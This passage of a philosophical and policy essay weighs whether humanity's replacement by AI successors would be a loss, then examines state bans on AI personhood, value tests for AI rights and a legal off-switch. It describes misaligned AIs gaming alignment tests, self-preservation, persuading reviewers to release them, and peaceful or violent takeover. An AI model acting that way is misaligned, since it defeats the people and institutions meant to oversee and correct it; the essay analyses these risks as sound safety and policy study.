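In one hypothetical future, everyone now alive lives to 150 in good health. Nobody kills, robs or sterilises anyone, but people stop having children, perhaps because they prefer the company of AIs. The last human dies about a century and a half from now, in a world full of flourishing AIs. People who want humanity to continue can disagree about whether anything has gone wrong in this future, because they want different things to last.

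### Five things that could last

Someone who cares about the people now alive has nothing to regret, since they all live longer and better than their ancestors did, but the death of the last human is a total loss for someone who cares about the human species.

Human culture and projects would partly survive. AIs could perform Bach, speak Yoruba and finish the proofs that human mathematicians left behind. But no child would learn Yoruba from her grandmother, and there would be no babies to christen. Self-government could last almost to the end, since a few hundred very old people could still meet and vote. Kindness, fairness and love of knowledge might do better among AIs than they ever did among humans, so someone who cares about these values regardless of who holds them would see no loss.

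The species could also survive without human culture, projects or freedom. For example, AIs could keep ten million humans in a well-run reserve forever, decide which of them may have children, and teach them a language that AIs invented. Hardly anyone who hopes humanity will continue hopes for this. Most people probably want the species to last because they expect culture, projects and freedom to last with it.

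Coexistence proposals mainly protect persons and their property. A world in which people stopped having children would break none of the proposals' rules, since nobody in it takes anything from anyone. An advocate could therefore be right that shared law would keep every living person safe and still not have answered a critic who wants there to be future generations.

### Importance without a cosmic scale

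The best-known defence of favouring humans is *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006), in which the philosopher Bernard Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans could matter or fail to matter. Bertrand Russell wrote gloomily about how tiny and short-lived humans are in the universe. Williams thinks this gloom is confused, because there is no cosmic standard for human life to fall short of.

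That leaves our own point of view, from which humans matter a great deal. People who rush to save a human from a burning building may believe only that humans are more important to us, not that humans are more important than other creatures in some absolute sense. If Williams is right, Sutton cannot support succession by appealing to the point of view of the universe.

Other critics want a reason for the preference. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks we should consider each individual's traits, such as self-awareness and rationality, and ignore its species. Williams asks why those traits should count when being human does not. If they count because people value them, then being human should count too, since people also value that. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again depends on the cosmic point of view.

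This reply shows that people may care about humans as such, but it doesn't show that they must, so it doesn't defeat Singer. The university class notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* object that a person can also judge humans to be no more important than other creatures without taking a cosmic view, because she would be judging from a human point of view, just as Williams does. Similarly, Shiller can say that a happy life is good for whoever lives it without claiming that it is good from a cosmic point of view.

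Williams also attacks the ideal observer that many utilitarians imagine to correct for bias. This observer takes on everyone's suffering equally, and would presumably prefer happier successors to humans. Williams thinks that anyone who really felt all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that an observer who also counted happiness would not want that. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams by arguing that a sane person in such torment would find little consolation in other people's pleasures. Singer's position is stronger, because an observer can weigh pain without feeling it, as a doctor does when she decides which patient to treat first.

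### Keeping what already has value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping a valuable thing even when something of greater value could replace it. This conservatism has little to do with party politics. If an architect offered to knock down a town's good medieval chapel and build a slightly better one, someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would accept. Cohen's conservative would refuse, because she values the chapel itself as well as its beauty.

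Cohen distinguishes valuing a particular thing for its own sake from valuing it because of one's own connection with it, as a couple might value the chapel where they married. He adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of treating the whole world as material to improve. All three ideas could apply to humanity. It is a particular thing of value, we belong to it, and we could accept it as it is, as a parent accepts a child without comparing her with a better child who might have taken her place.

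It is less obvious what explains such cases. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, separates three explanations and prefers one he calls object-affecting conservatism. The name recalls the person-affecting views that count against Shiller, and extending those views to things has some appeal. On this view, demolishing the chapel is a loss to that chapel, whereas a chapel that nobody builds loses nothing. One could then say that the childless world is bad for humanity even though it is bad for no individual human.

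A consequentialist, who judges actions by how much value they produce, can try to accommodate this point. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that historical significance can be a source of value, which explains many of Cohen's cases without any bias. The old chapel may be worth more than the new one because of its age. Humans have a very long history that no newly built AI could match.

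The value of human history can be outweighed, though. In the example used to illustrate Shiller's argument, the artificial creatures' total welfare of 90 billion exceeded the humans' by 20 billion. If human history is worth 25 billion, it more than closes that gap, and we should keep the humans. But if the creatures' total were 90 trillion, adding 25 billion to the human side would make no practical difference.

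Cohen's bias faces a similar problem. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains his essay, describes the bias as non-absolute. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes Cohen declining to say how far we should honour it when it conflicts with other truths. Cohen's conservatism is therefore a good answer to someone who offers a slightly better species, but a weaker answer to successionists, who promise an enormously better one.

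Once AIs of real value exist, a conservative has the same kind of reason not to delete them for an upgrade as not to replace humans. This conservatism therefore fits coexistence better than it fits either replacing humans or treating every AI as a disposable tool.

### Why people need someone to come after them

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argues that we depend on later generations more than we realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many things would then seem less worth doing. A researcher might give up on a cure for cancer that was decades away, or a campaigner on a reform that would take as long.

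The asteroid would kill people the reader loves, which could explain the despair. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but the human race has become infertile. He thinks people would still lose confidence in much of what they do. He concludes that, in some ways, the future existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

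The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, commenting in the same book, replied that many activities, such as enjoying music or relieving pain, would still be worthwhile without a future. That seems right, but it limits Scheffler's argument more than it refutes it, because people would still lose the activities that need successors.

Neither scenario includes AIs, which could take over some of those activities. Whether our successors have to be human depends on what we hope to pass on. A mathematician might be content to leave her unfinished proof to an AI that loved mathematics. She might feel differently if the AI could have finished it in a second at any time, because then it would not need her half of the work. Someone trying to revive a dying language wants people to speak it at home, and an AI that speaks it perfectly would not achieve that.

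Scheffler's argument also starts from how people would feel. If the inhabitants of the childless world are cheerful about being the last people, the argument gives less reason to object to their choice. But each couple may have chosen not to have children while hoping that others would, like the families in the valley who each sold a farm and were sorry when all the farms were gone.

### Preferring one's own kind

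In the LessWrong post *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery says she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she objects to successionists because they deny this preference altogether. Opponents often ask her why value should require biological humans. She agrees that such a definition of value would be hard to justify, but says she is not relying on one.

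Panickssery adds that biology has hardwired the preference in her. A commenter replied that biology had also given him a strong desire to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. The origin of a desire cannot justify it, so Panickssery needs to say that she still approves of this one on reflection. She can plausibly say so, since most people who reflect on their love for their families still approve of it. The commenter also thought that humans might one day love some AIs as much as they love grandchildren, and said he would want to meet a successor before accepting it.

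Another commenter defended her on person-affecting grounds, arguing that AIs nobody has made cannot mind not existing. But the same is true of humans nobody has conceived, so in the childless world neither group has a complaint. If something is wrong there, it must be because of what existing people want or the value of what is ending.

Panickssery accepts very slow change to humanity if each generation grows out of the one before and endorses it, as humans came from apes. She contrasts this with a story in which apes raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over. A better species ends up in charge in both cases, but the llamas are not descended from the apes.

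If someone uploaded her family and ran their lives and evolution at great speed, she thinks she might accept the resulting descendants, provided every generation had really lived. She might even edit her own genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, if she could reflect on each step. So she wants a line of descent to last, and the species matters less to her than it first appears.

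Her condition that people endorse each step is stricter than Hanson's acceptance of generational drift, but it may be hard to apply. One commenter wrote that in 2010 he would have been horrified by the person he had become by 2025, though by then he fully approved of the changes. Approval afterwards proves little, as Carlsmith argued about drift. If people have to approve beforehand, the condition would rule out some changes they would later be glad of.

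### The comparison with racism

Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, thinks that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism or sexism. Williams had replied to this charge that racists, when asked to justify themselves, usually made some further claim, such as that black people were less intelligent, and that these claims were false. People who help a human because she is human do not rely on any further claim. Savulescu objects that racists could also stop giving such justifications. Grau answers that Williams was describing how prejudices actually work, not how they could work. This is a fair account of Williams, who admits that the difference does not prove that favouring humans is free of prejudice. But a racist who gave no justification would be no better than one who did.

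Williams also points out that animals cannot ask for a justification or argue back, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about women or people of other races is already prejudiced. An AI that can sign a contract and argue in court can argue back, unlike an animal. Williams says that anyone who thought the only question about intelligent aliens was how we should treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem". His defence of favouring humans over animals therefore does not carry over to AIs unchanged.

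Williams's comparison with loyalty to a group does carry over to AIs. If aliens threatened to absorb humanity, some people would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", much as a Basque separatist might appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks people already have this idea of loyalty to their species but seldom need to put it into words, because no other creature on Earth could make a rival appeal, whereas AIs could.

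Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, since it depends on facts about chromosomes or who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon. We would probably not mind much, so he infers that species cannot matter to us. Grau replies that we would still count these people as human, because the ordinary idea of a human being is not a biologist's definition. This is a good reply, but it makes the boundary between humans and AI less firm than some opponents of AI succession would like. If silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, an AI that grew up among us and shared our way of life might come to count as human too.

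Nearly everyone accepts some partiality, usually within limits. A mother may pay for her own daughter's piano lessons and not for a stranger's, but she may not injure a rival before a competition or favor her daughter when judging it. By the same standard, people may choose to raise children instead of building more AIs, and may refuse to die out for the sake of happier beings. But they may not torture a conscious AI for fun, and if the law gives AIs rights, a judge may not rule against one merely because the other party is human.

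Favouring one's own kind also does not require indifference to others. Williams points out that the word "humane" covers compassion for animals, which he regards as part of a human outlook. Grau defends the moral importance of being human and also finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing".

A racist might also say that he merely prefers his own kind. The class notes on Williams raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable, and whether shared relationships could justify them. Relationships help justify a preference for humans but can't fully justify it, because most people have no more contact with a stranger on another continent than with an AI, and may have much less. It also matters whether the preference harms others. Segregation harms people who already exist, whereas wanting there to be humans in 200 years harms nobody by itself. Acting on that wish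 could still harm AIs that already existed and needed the same land or energy, so the preference is easiest to defend when people are deciding which AIs to create.

Power matters too. Williams observes that many people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but sympathise with it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. As long as companies own AIs and can delete them, "humans first" is the slogan of a dominant group. If AIs came to control nearly everything, the same words might sound more like a minority's plea to keep its way of life.

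### Survival or control

In Williams's most difficult case, the aliens are reasonable, very benevolent, and much more successful than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's species or culture leads to trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join the aliens on principle, and he expects utilitarians to collaborate with them.

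These aliens would let everyone survive, so anyone who objects to them must value something besides survival. According to Grau, Savulescu does not seem to object to their programme of improvement. If aliens instead wanted to kill us to make a better world, Savulescu would allow people to resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this abandons the moral question of whether resistance could be right as well as understandable. Singer answers without hesitation that we should be on "the side that does what is right". He thinks it fanciful that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find our removal necessary to avoid far greater misery, but he would accept that verdict.

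Partiality supports some control. Parents who love their children want to bring them up themselves, and most would refuse to hand them over to a stranger who could do it slightly better. But loving one's family does not entitle that family to run the town. Likewise, a nation can want to govern itself without claiming a right to govern its neighbours. So attachment to humanity can justify wanting humans to run human affairs, but it gives them no special claim to run the affairs of AIs or to decide what happens in distant galaxies.

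A comment on Panickssery's post, beginning "There are two moral worldviews", proposes dividing the universe on roughly these lines. It describes Mundane Mandy, who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, and Galaxy-brain Gavin, who is impartial and does not care what minds are made of. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years, and Gavin would get the rest, out to 45 billion. By volume, Mandy's share would be about a thousandth of 1 per cent, which is far more than she needs and a negligible loss to Gavin.

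Others in the discussion were not convinced. One said that Mandy would not risk everything she cares about for a small chance of Gavin's utopia. Another argued that separate territories cannot settle disputes about what goes on inside them. If a strict religious community forces its children to conform, outsiders who care about those children will not be satisfied by having their own planet. Similarly, AIs might object to how humans treated the AIs in the human zone. Humans and AIs would also start out sharing one planet, with the same courts and power stations, so it would be hard to say which affairs belong to humans alone.

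AIs may also make better decisions than humans. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should eventually let aligned, well-tested AIs make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. He thinks this would be much better than locking in the values people have now.

Someone who values self-government for its own sake could accept much of this, as people accept independent courts and central banks. But an AI that follows moral arguments wherever they lead might be persuaded by Shiller's. A person who is partial to humanity therefore has reason not to let the AI decide, at the least, whether humans should go on existing and governing themselves. Someone like Singer would have no such reason, because if the AI really were a fair and far-sighted judge, he would want us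 to follow its advice on that question too.

### What a successor would need

Scott Alexander is more willing than Panickssery to accept a successor, depending on what it is like. His *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) compares two stories. In the pessimistic one, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and fills the galaxy with them. It has no experiences, makes no art and is curious only about what helps it make paperclips. In the optimistic one, humans and AIs live together in peace, some of them merge, and eventually AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They argue about philosophy and politics, put up monuments to great robots of the past, and remember humans fondly.

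In the optimistic story, humans either stay on Earth or die out, "maybe because sexbots were more fun than real relationships". That is very nearly the childless world. Alexander treats an outcome close enough to this story as basically fine, whereas Panickssery would regard it as the end of her line, even if they agreed on all the facts.

Alexander would want successors to be conscious, because the permanent disappearance of consciousness might be a total loss. He would also be more willing to accept them if they were clearly separate individuals, because many copies of one model might work together more like a single mind than a nation. He hopes they would care about art, science and philosophy. Any AI with a goal will study physics if that helps, but music may come from quirks of the human brain, and training an AI ruthlessly for one purpose could remove any similar quirks.

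Not all of these carry the same weight. Someone who cared only about happiness would not think less of a very happy hive mind because it never painted anything. Alexander could reply that people want more from their own lives than pleasure, and would not exchange their friends and work for a machine that stimulated the right part of the brain. That is a good reason to look for more than happiness in a successor, but it does not show that the list should include music rather than, say, something AIs enjoy that we cannot imagine. The list describes what we would recognise as worthwhile, and Williams would add that we have no other place to start.

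Alexander does not expect humans to merge with AIs by default, though merging might seem to avoid the choice. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, human players working with computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. He thinks that by the time people can merge with AIs, doing so will no longer make them more capable than AIs alone.

Alexander is uneasy about being replaced even by a successor with every trait on the list. He imagines advanced aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. They are presumably conscious and have hopes of their own, but he would still fight them. He doubts that this makes him a speciesist, since nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He bases his argument on rights to life, liberty and property, and would be most willing to accept replacement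 by AIs that did not use force.

The comparison is persuasive about killing, but it also applies when no one is threatened. A Native American who wants her grandchildren to speak her language is not a racist either. Rights to life and property do not protect what she wants, because a language can die out through millions of free choices. Alexander's condition about force rules out the alien fleet but allows the childless world, so people who find that world sad need the kind of reason that Cohen, Scheffler or Panickssery offers.

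### Refusing to rank values

The LessWrong post on alignment and succession discussed under "amounts to accepting" attacks successionism. Its author compares successionists to someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and fuller than real ones. An engineer could supply more of whatever quality we name as the point of a forest and still leave out everything we forgot to mention. The author instead recommends "a certain territoriality", meaning that people may protect their own corner of the universe without having to prove that it is the best use of the atoms.

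One commenter argued that opponents of succession cannot rule it out, whether or not they say what makes the universe valuable. If they don't, he expects AI developers to pursue their desires by building AIs, and the AIs to pursue theirs by taking the universe. If they do, they may learn that replacing humans would produce more of what they value. He also called the forest a poor example, because he would be delighted to visit an improved forest with giant trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes.

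The claim about ranking values assumes that value is a quantity, like litres of water, whose source does not matter. People can rank outcomes in other ways. A commenter on Panickssery's post suggested that humans should be part of the future simply because they are already here, even if nobody starting with an empty universe would have a reason to create them. Cohen's conservative could agree, but she would still have to say whether any successor could be good enough to outweigh that reason. She might say no, as most parents would about replacing their children with better ones.

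The claim about refusing to rank humans and AIs rests on a confusion between accepting that someone may want something and letting them have it. A football supporter can think it reasonable for the other side to want to win and still hope they lose. Similarly, humans who defend their own future are not committed to letting AIs pursue theirs unopposed.

But the commenter has found a real weakness in territoriality, which gives humans a reason to protect themselves but gives AIs no reason to leave them alone. It works well for whoever is stronger, and humans may not be stronger for long. They would do better with rules that AIs also had reason to accept, so a person who refuses to justify her attachment to humanity may still want something like the shared law that Hanson recommends. Since AIs could displace humans without breaking such a law, she would have to bargain for more than property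 rights. She could openly favor humanity when she did so, and the AIs could be just as partial to their own kind.

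## Refusing or limiting AI rights as a way to avoid replacement

One way to try to keep humans in charge without bargaining with AIs is to deny or limit their legal rights. If AIs cannot own property, sue or vote, they seem to have no lawful way of taking over. Four American states have passed laws denying AIs legal personhood, while some philosophers and lawyers would grant AIs certain rights and withhold or limit others. These policies can prevent replacement only if AIs would need legal rights to displace humans, and they may not need them.

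### State bans on AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that ban legal personhood for AIs, declare that AIs cannot be conscious, or do both. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), such bills had become law in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee by September 2026. Idaho's statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but protects the status of existing companies. Tennessee's April 2026 law excludes AI, algorithms, software and all machines from the definition of "person", according to a summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

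The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a more detailed bill that Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, declares AI systems "nonsentient" and denies them every form of legal personhood. An AI could not marry, own or control property, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. Anything it earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and its owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused. As of June 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page listed three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote.

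These laws change little at first, because AIs have no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases. They would prevent AIs from lawfully owning most of the world, at least in the states that pass them, but they would do much less to keep humans making the decisions.

A haulage firm could let an AI set prices, choose suppliers and decide whom to hire. Idaho's law would not affect such a firm. Ohio's bill would require human managers, but they could approve whatever the AI recommended. Owners would also have to maintain "proper oversight" of any AI likely to affect people's welfare, property or safety, but the bill doesn't define "proper". If the AI usually made better decisions, managers who overruled it would usually cost the firm money. Humans would still receive the profits and sign every decision, but the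 AI might be making those decisions.

Most sponsors were not trying to solve this problem. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on the bills, identifies four main motives: religion, liability, child safety and opposition to legal rights for rivers and other natural things. Claggett told a reporter that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human (Evans, 2025, *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*). He wants courts to hold a person responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

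A few sponsors come closer to a fear of replacement. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that have appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who have tried to run chatbots for public office. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* quotes the North Dakota sponsor as saying that groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out Congress, phase out the state legislatures". But a definition of "person" would not prevent a government from handing its decisions to a machine that is legally its property.

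The bans may not last either. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) points out that none of the bills has an expiry date and suggests that legislatures renew them every ten years as the science develops. For someone worried about replacement, the drawback is that AIs would be more capable and have more influence over voters at each renewal. However, a legislature can repeal even a permanent ban by an ordinary vote. People might demand repeal if they wanted to marry their companion robots, free them or leave them money. Alexander and colleagues expect such wishes to strain laws that treat AIs as objects.

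### Accountability and equality among humans

Two recent cases against AI personhood are more about relations among humans than about replacement. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, a reply to someone who wanted to recognise AI persons, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so making an artefact a legal person would "break justice and democracy". She argues that something a manufacturer can copy quickly would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility. She adds that giving some humans too much power, or recognising too little in others, does similar damage.

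If a company could register a million AIs, each with the right to sue and to donate to campaigns, its owners would gain enormous influence. This is a serious objection to AI rights, but it depends on AIs serving their owners, whereas critics of coexistence worry about AIs that answer to no human. If Bryson is right that AIs would merely extend the power of capital, humans would keep control of the world, though perhaps only very few of them would hold it.

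In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, John Ehrett (2026) expects personhood for AIs to cause four kinds of harm. Companies would find it easier to escape liability for what their AIs did. Developers would gain political power, because AIs need hardware to exist, and developers could claim to speak for the "helpless" AIs in their data centres. Relationships with AIs would lose their stigma, making people lonelier and less likely to start families. Treating intelligence as the basis of personhood would encourage people to think less of humans with intellectual disabilities.

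The arguments about liability, developers' power and the treatment of disabled people concern accountability or equality among humans. The family argument has some bearing on replacement, since a society whose members preferred AI partners might slowly die out without anyone using force. But people can form such attachments while AIs are property. *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (Alexander and Simon, 2025) cites a survey in which 19 per cent of about 1,000 American high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Ehrett claims that legal recognition would make such relationships more common, because people learn from the law what is normal. A ban on AI marriage could address that concern without settling whether an AI may own a bank account.

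Ehrett also doubts that an AI could bear legal duties. New York courts refused to treat two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, as legal persons partly because chimpanzees cannot be held accountable for what they do. A court could, however, hold an AI with goals and property accountable by fining it or, as AI Frontiers suggests, cutting off its access to computing power. Ehrett also raises a harder question, which is whether the chatbot or the underlying model would be responsible if a chatbot harmed someone. The model runs across many data centres and may be holding millions of other conversations.

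He also warns against giving AIs rights out of fear that very powerful ones will one day punish people who refused them. This is a fair objection to appeasement, but it doesn't answer Salib and Goldstein. They argue that AIs would keep the peace for the sake of future trade, and they don't assume that AIs would bear a grudge.

### Rights only for AIs that share human values

Humans could withhold rights only until an AI had shown that it shared their values, so that a misaligned AI would never acquire lawful power. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, also urges caution. In an interview quoted in the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship's *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety* (2026), he says that AIs already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down".

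If the test of values worked, this policy might protect human self-government better than a ban would. Most people want humans to keep governing themselves, so an AI that truly shared their values would have reason to leave important decisions to them, even if it were rich. But an AI's values could change after the test, as in Barnett's 2023 scenario, in which AIs drift until they stop listening to humans. The policy would therefore need repeated tests and a way to take rights back from AIs that failed.

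The test would also be hardest to trust for the most capable AIs, where mistakes would matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 AIs apply for rights and 100 of them are misaligned. The test passes 95 per cent of the aligned AIs and 10 per cent of the misaligned ones, so 865 AIs get rights, of which 10, or about 1 per cent, are misaligned. If the misaligned AIs then become capable enough to recognise the test and give the answers examiners want, all 100 pass and make up more than 10 per cent of the AIs with rights. The examiners would see only that more applicants were passing.

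Another objection is that the policy would give rights to the AIs that need them least. An AI that cares about people will probably treat them well whether or not it can own anything. Rights are supposed to change the behaviour of an AI that doesn't care about people but could do well by trading with them, but the policy denies rights to this AI. If it expects to fail the test, it has more reason to cheat, hide or fight. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) make a similar point about shutting AIs down. They accept that an AI without rights may take less paperwork to switch off, but it may also be less inclined to cooperate. They compare bringing in a willing suspect with defusing a minefield in a hailstorm, which is harder even though it involves nobody's rights.

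Humans might do better to make rights depend on conduct, as Salib and Goldstein propose. Conduct is easier to check than values, and even a misaligned AI could keep its contracts and report its use of computing power. It would then have a reason to behave well as long as it valued its rights and feared losing them, but it would lose that reason if it became strong enough to ignore inspectors. Requiring good conduct also wouldn't stop law-abiding AIs from gradually buying most of the economy, which a test of values is at least meant to prevent.

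### Options for AIs of doubtful status

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, considers AIs that might be conscious and deserve the same moral consideration as humans, but might equally be sophisticated artefacts. He advises against creating them, because giving them full rights could sacrifice human lives for things with no interests, while refusing could amount to slavery and murder. If people create them anyway, he sees five options, which differ greatly in how well they protect human control.

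If AIs remained property, as the law now treats them, humans could monitor, modify or delete them at will. Humans would keep all formal authority, though they could still let it become merely nominal. If AIs that might be persons instead got full human rights, those rights would include the vote, privacy, and the freedom to earn money and reproduce. Schwitzgebel warns that such AIs could gain enormous political influence and wealth, and that the danger to human existence would grow if nobody could closely monitor them. Full rights would do the least to preserve human control, which would end sooner if the AIs were more capable.

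The third option is to protect AIs roughly as the law protects dogs or laboratory animals. People could not abuse them for fun or delete them without a good reason, but the AIs could not own property or vote. Human political control would be about as secure as if AIs had no rights. Schwitzgebel thinks this would burden humans little because they would sacrifice the AIs whenever the burden became more than minimal. AIs capable of resisting might not accept such terms.

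A fourth option would scale an AI's rights to the probability that it deserves them. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI called Billy that has a 15 per cent chance of deserving full human rights. A rescuer would choose seven Billies over one human, because 7 × 0.15 is slightly more than 1, but would choose the human over six Billies. Billy would have 15 per cent of a vote and might pay an 85 per cent tax on his income.

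The reduced vote would not protect human control for long. Suppose a country has 200 million human voters and companies create a million AIs a day. If each AI had a full vote, AIs would have as many votes as humans after 200 days. If each had 15 per cent of a vote, this would take about 1,333 days, or less than four years.

The tax would be a much stronger protection. In the earlier example, human wealth grew by 3 per cent a year and AI wealth by 25 per cent, and AIs overtook humans in year 24. If an 85 per cent tax reduced the growth of AI wealth to 3.75 per cent, AIs would need more than 600 years. But the tax would fall if people became more confident that AIs were persons. If they put the probability at 50 per cent, AIs would pay half their income and could overtake humans in year 53. AIs could also abolish the tax much earlier if they had a majority of votes.

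Schwitzgebel calls his last option patchy rights, meaning full rights in some areas and none in others. AIs might have full protection against robbery, assault and murder but no privacy, and officials could pause or modify them after a formal process. He thinks withholding the vote and reproduction would be easier to defend than withholding speech and travel. An AI with no property could be so dependent on others that it was practically a slave, so he suggests capping income and wealth at a "generously middle class" level.

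This would do more than his other limited options to protect human control without leaving AIs entirely dependent. It addresses both votes and wealth, whereas giving each AI a fraction of a vote becomes dangerous when there are enough AIs. But the limit on numbers would have to apply to companies as well as AIs. A billion AIs with $500,000 each would own $500 trillion, roughly the total wealth of the world's households today. AIs with full speech rights could also campaign to remove the other limits. They would have a strong moral argument, because Schwitzgebel himself says that if they are persons, patchy rights would make them second-class citizens in a highly oppressive system.

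His preferred policy of not creating such AIs would avoid this injustice, but would not by itself prevent replacement. Companies could still build AIs that almost everyone agreed were not conscious and let them run the economy. That would be just as worrying for people who fear losing human control, and it would give people who fear a future without conscious experience more reason to worry.

### An off-switch for a legal person

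Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Simon, a philosopher, think AIs could have strong rights and still have a mandatory off-switch. If an AI's personhood resembled a company's, the state could dissolve it. An AI that the law recognises as a natural person is a harder case, because a government can deny such a person legal identity (official recognition that the person exists) but cannot cancel the person's fundamental rights.

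Alexander and Simon ask what American law should do if someone builds an AI that qualifies as a natural person. They do not claim that present AIs qualify, and they don't recommend building any that would. Such an AI would plausibly have a right to continue existing, and humans have a right to protection from catastrophic harm. Courts already weigh people's liberty against public safety when the state quarantines someone with an infectious disease, commits a dangerous patient to hospital or detains a suspect before trial. Alexander and Simon would similarly allow officials to suspend an AI, saving its learned parameters and current state so it could resume later. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

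Suspension might be less severe for an AI than prison is for a human, because the AI would not experience the wait or grow old. But if officials never switched it back on, suspension would have the same effect as deletion. Courts would therefore need to set limits or review each case regularly, and every review would give a dangerous AI a chance to persuade someone to release it.

The proposal is a good answer to Bengio's claim that rights would forbid a shutdown, but a less complete answer to the charge of replacement, because Alexander and Simon are balancing AI rights against human safety. A judge could suspend an AI that was planning a cyberattack, but would have no such reason to suspend one that had lawfully bought a thousand farms or one whose advice ministers always followed. Courts do not detain people for being rich or persuasive, so the more closely an AI's rights resembled a human's,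 the harder it would be to stop it from gaining influence peacefully.

The off-switch might also fail on more capable AIs. Alexander and Simon suggest regular safety reviews, perhaps by a trusted AI such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI. Humans would then rely on one AI to tell them when to suspend another. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, which the two direct, concedes that the law could do little if robots decided to kill humans. It hopes that fair and open procedures would persuade AIs to give people a chance. That might work on AIs that cared about fairness, but others would need another reason to submit.

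### Whether humans would lose control anyway

Advocates of AI rights can reply to the charge of replacement by asking what would happen without those rights:

1. Firms and governments could hand over decisions step by step to AIs that they own.
2. Humans could therefore lose control while AIs remained property.
3. AI rights are then not necessary for replacement in the sense of humans ceasing to decide.
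4. To object to AI rights on this ground, a critic must show that they make replacement more likely, bring it sooner or make it harder to reverse.

AI Frontiers accepts that legal rights might help an AI gain wealth and political power, but adds that a powerful enough AI might gain them without rights. Companies could also use their own rights to protect the influence of AIs they own. After a teenager who had been using Character.AI's chatbots died by suicide, his parents sued the company. According to Ehrett, the company's lawyers argued that the American right to free speech covers speech from any source. The judge said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she did not rule out the argument. If higher courts accepted it, a company might be able to resist limits on what its AIs told voters, even though the AIs themselves had no right to speak.

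The argument shows that banning AI rights would not be enough to prevent replacement, but granting them could still make replacement more likely, just as smoking makes lung cancer much more likely even though nonsmokers also get it. Whether AI rights have this effect depends partly on which kind of replacement a critic fears.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

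| | AIs seize power violently | Humans lose control peacefully | Humans keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI rights | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| With AI rights | 10% | 60% | 30% |

On these figures, AI rights halve the risk of violence but raise the chance of losing human control from 50 to 70 per cent, so someone who cared only about avoiding violence would support them and someone who cared only about control would oppose them. Most people would count both outcomes as losses. If *w* is how bad a peaceful loss of control is compared with a violent one, from 0 (not bad at all) to 1 (equally bad), the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.3*w* without AI rights and 0.1 + 0.6*w* with them. Rights are therefore the better choice only if *w* is less than one third. Barnett would put *w* at or near zero, while Kulveit, who regards even a comfortable loss of control as an existential catastrophe, would put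 it much higher, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the law from the same forecast.

Rights could bring replacement sooner or delay it. AIs that kept their earnings could invest them without any human owner, and their wealth might grow quickly. But companies have less reason to build AIs that can leave and work for themselves, as Salib agreed. AIs with rights could also charge for their labour, so firms might keep human staff for longer. Rights could therefore delay automation but leave AIs with more of its rewards.

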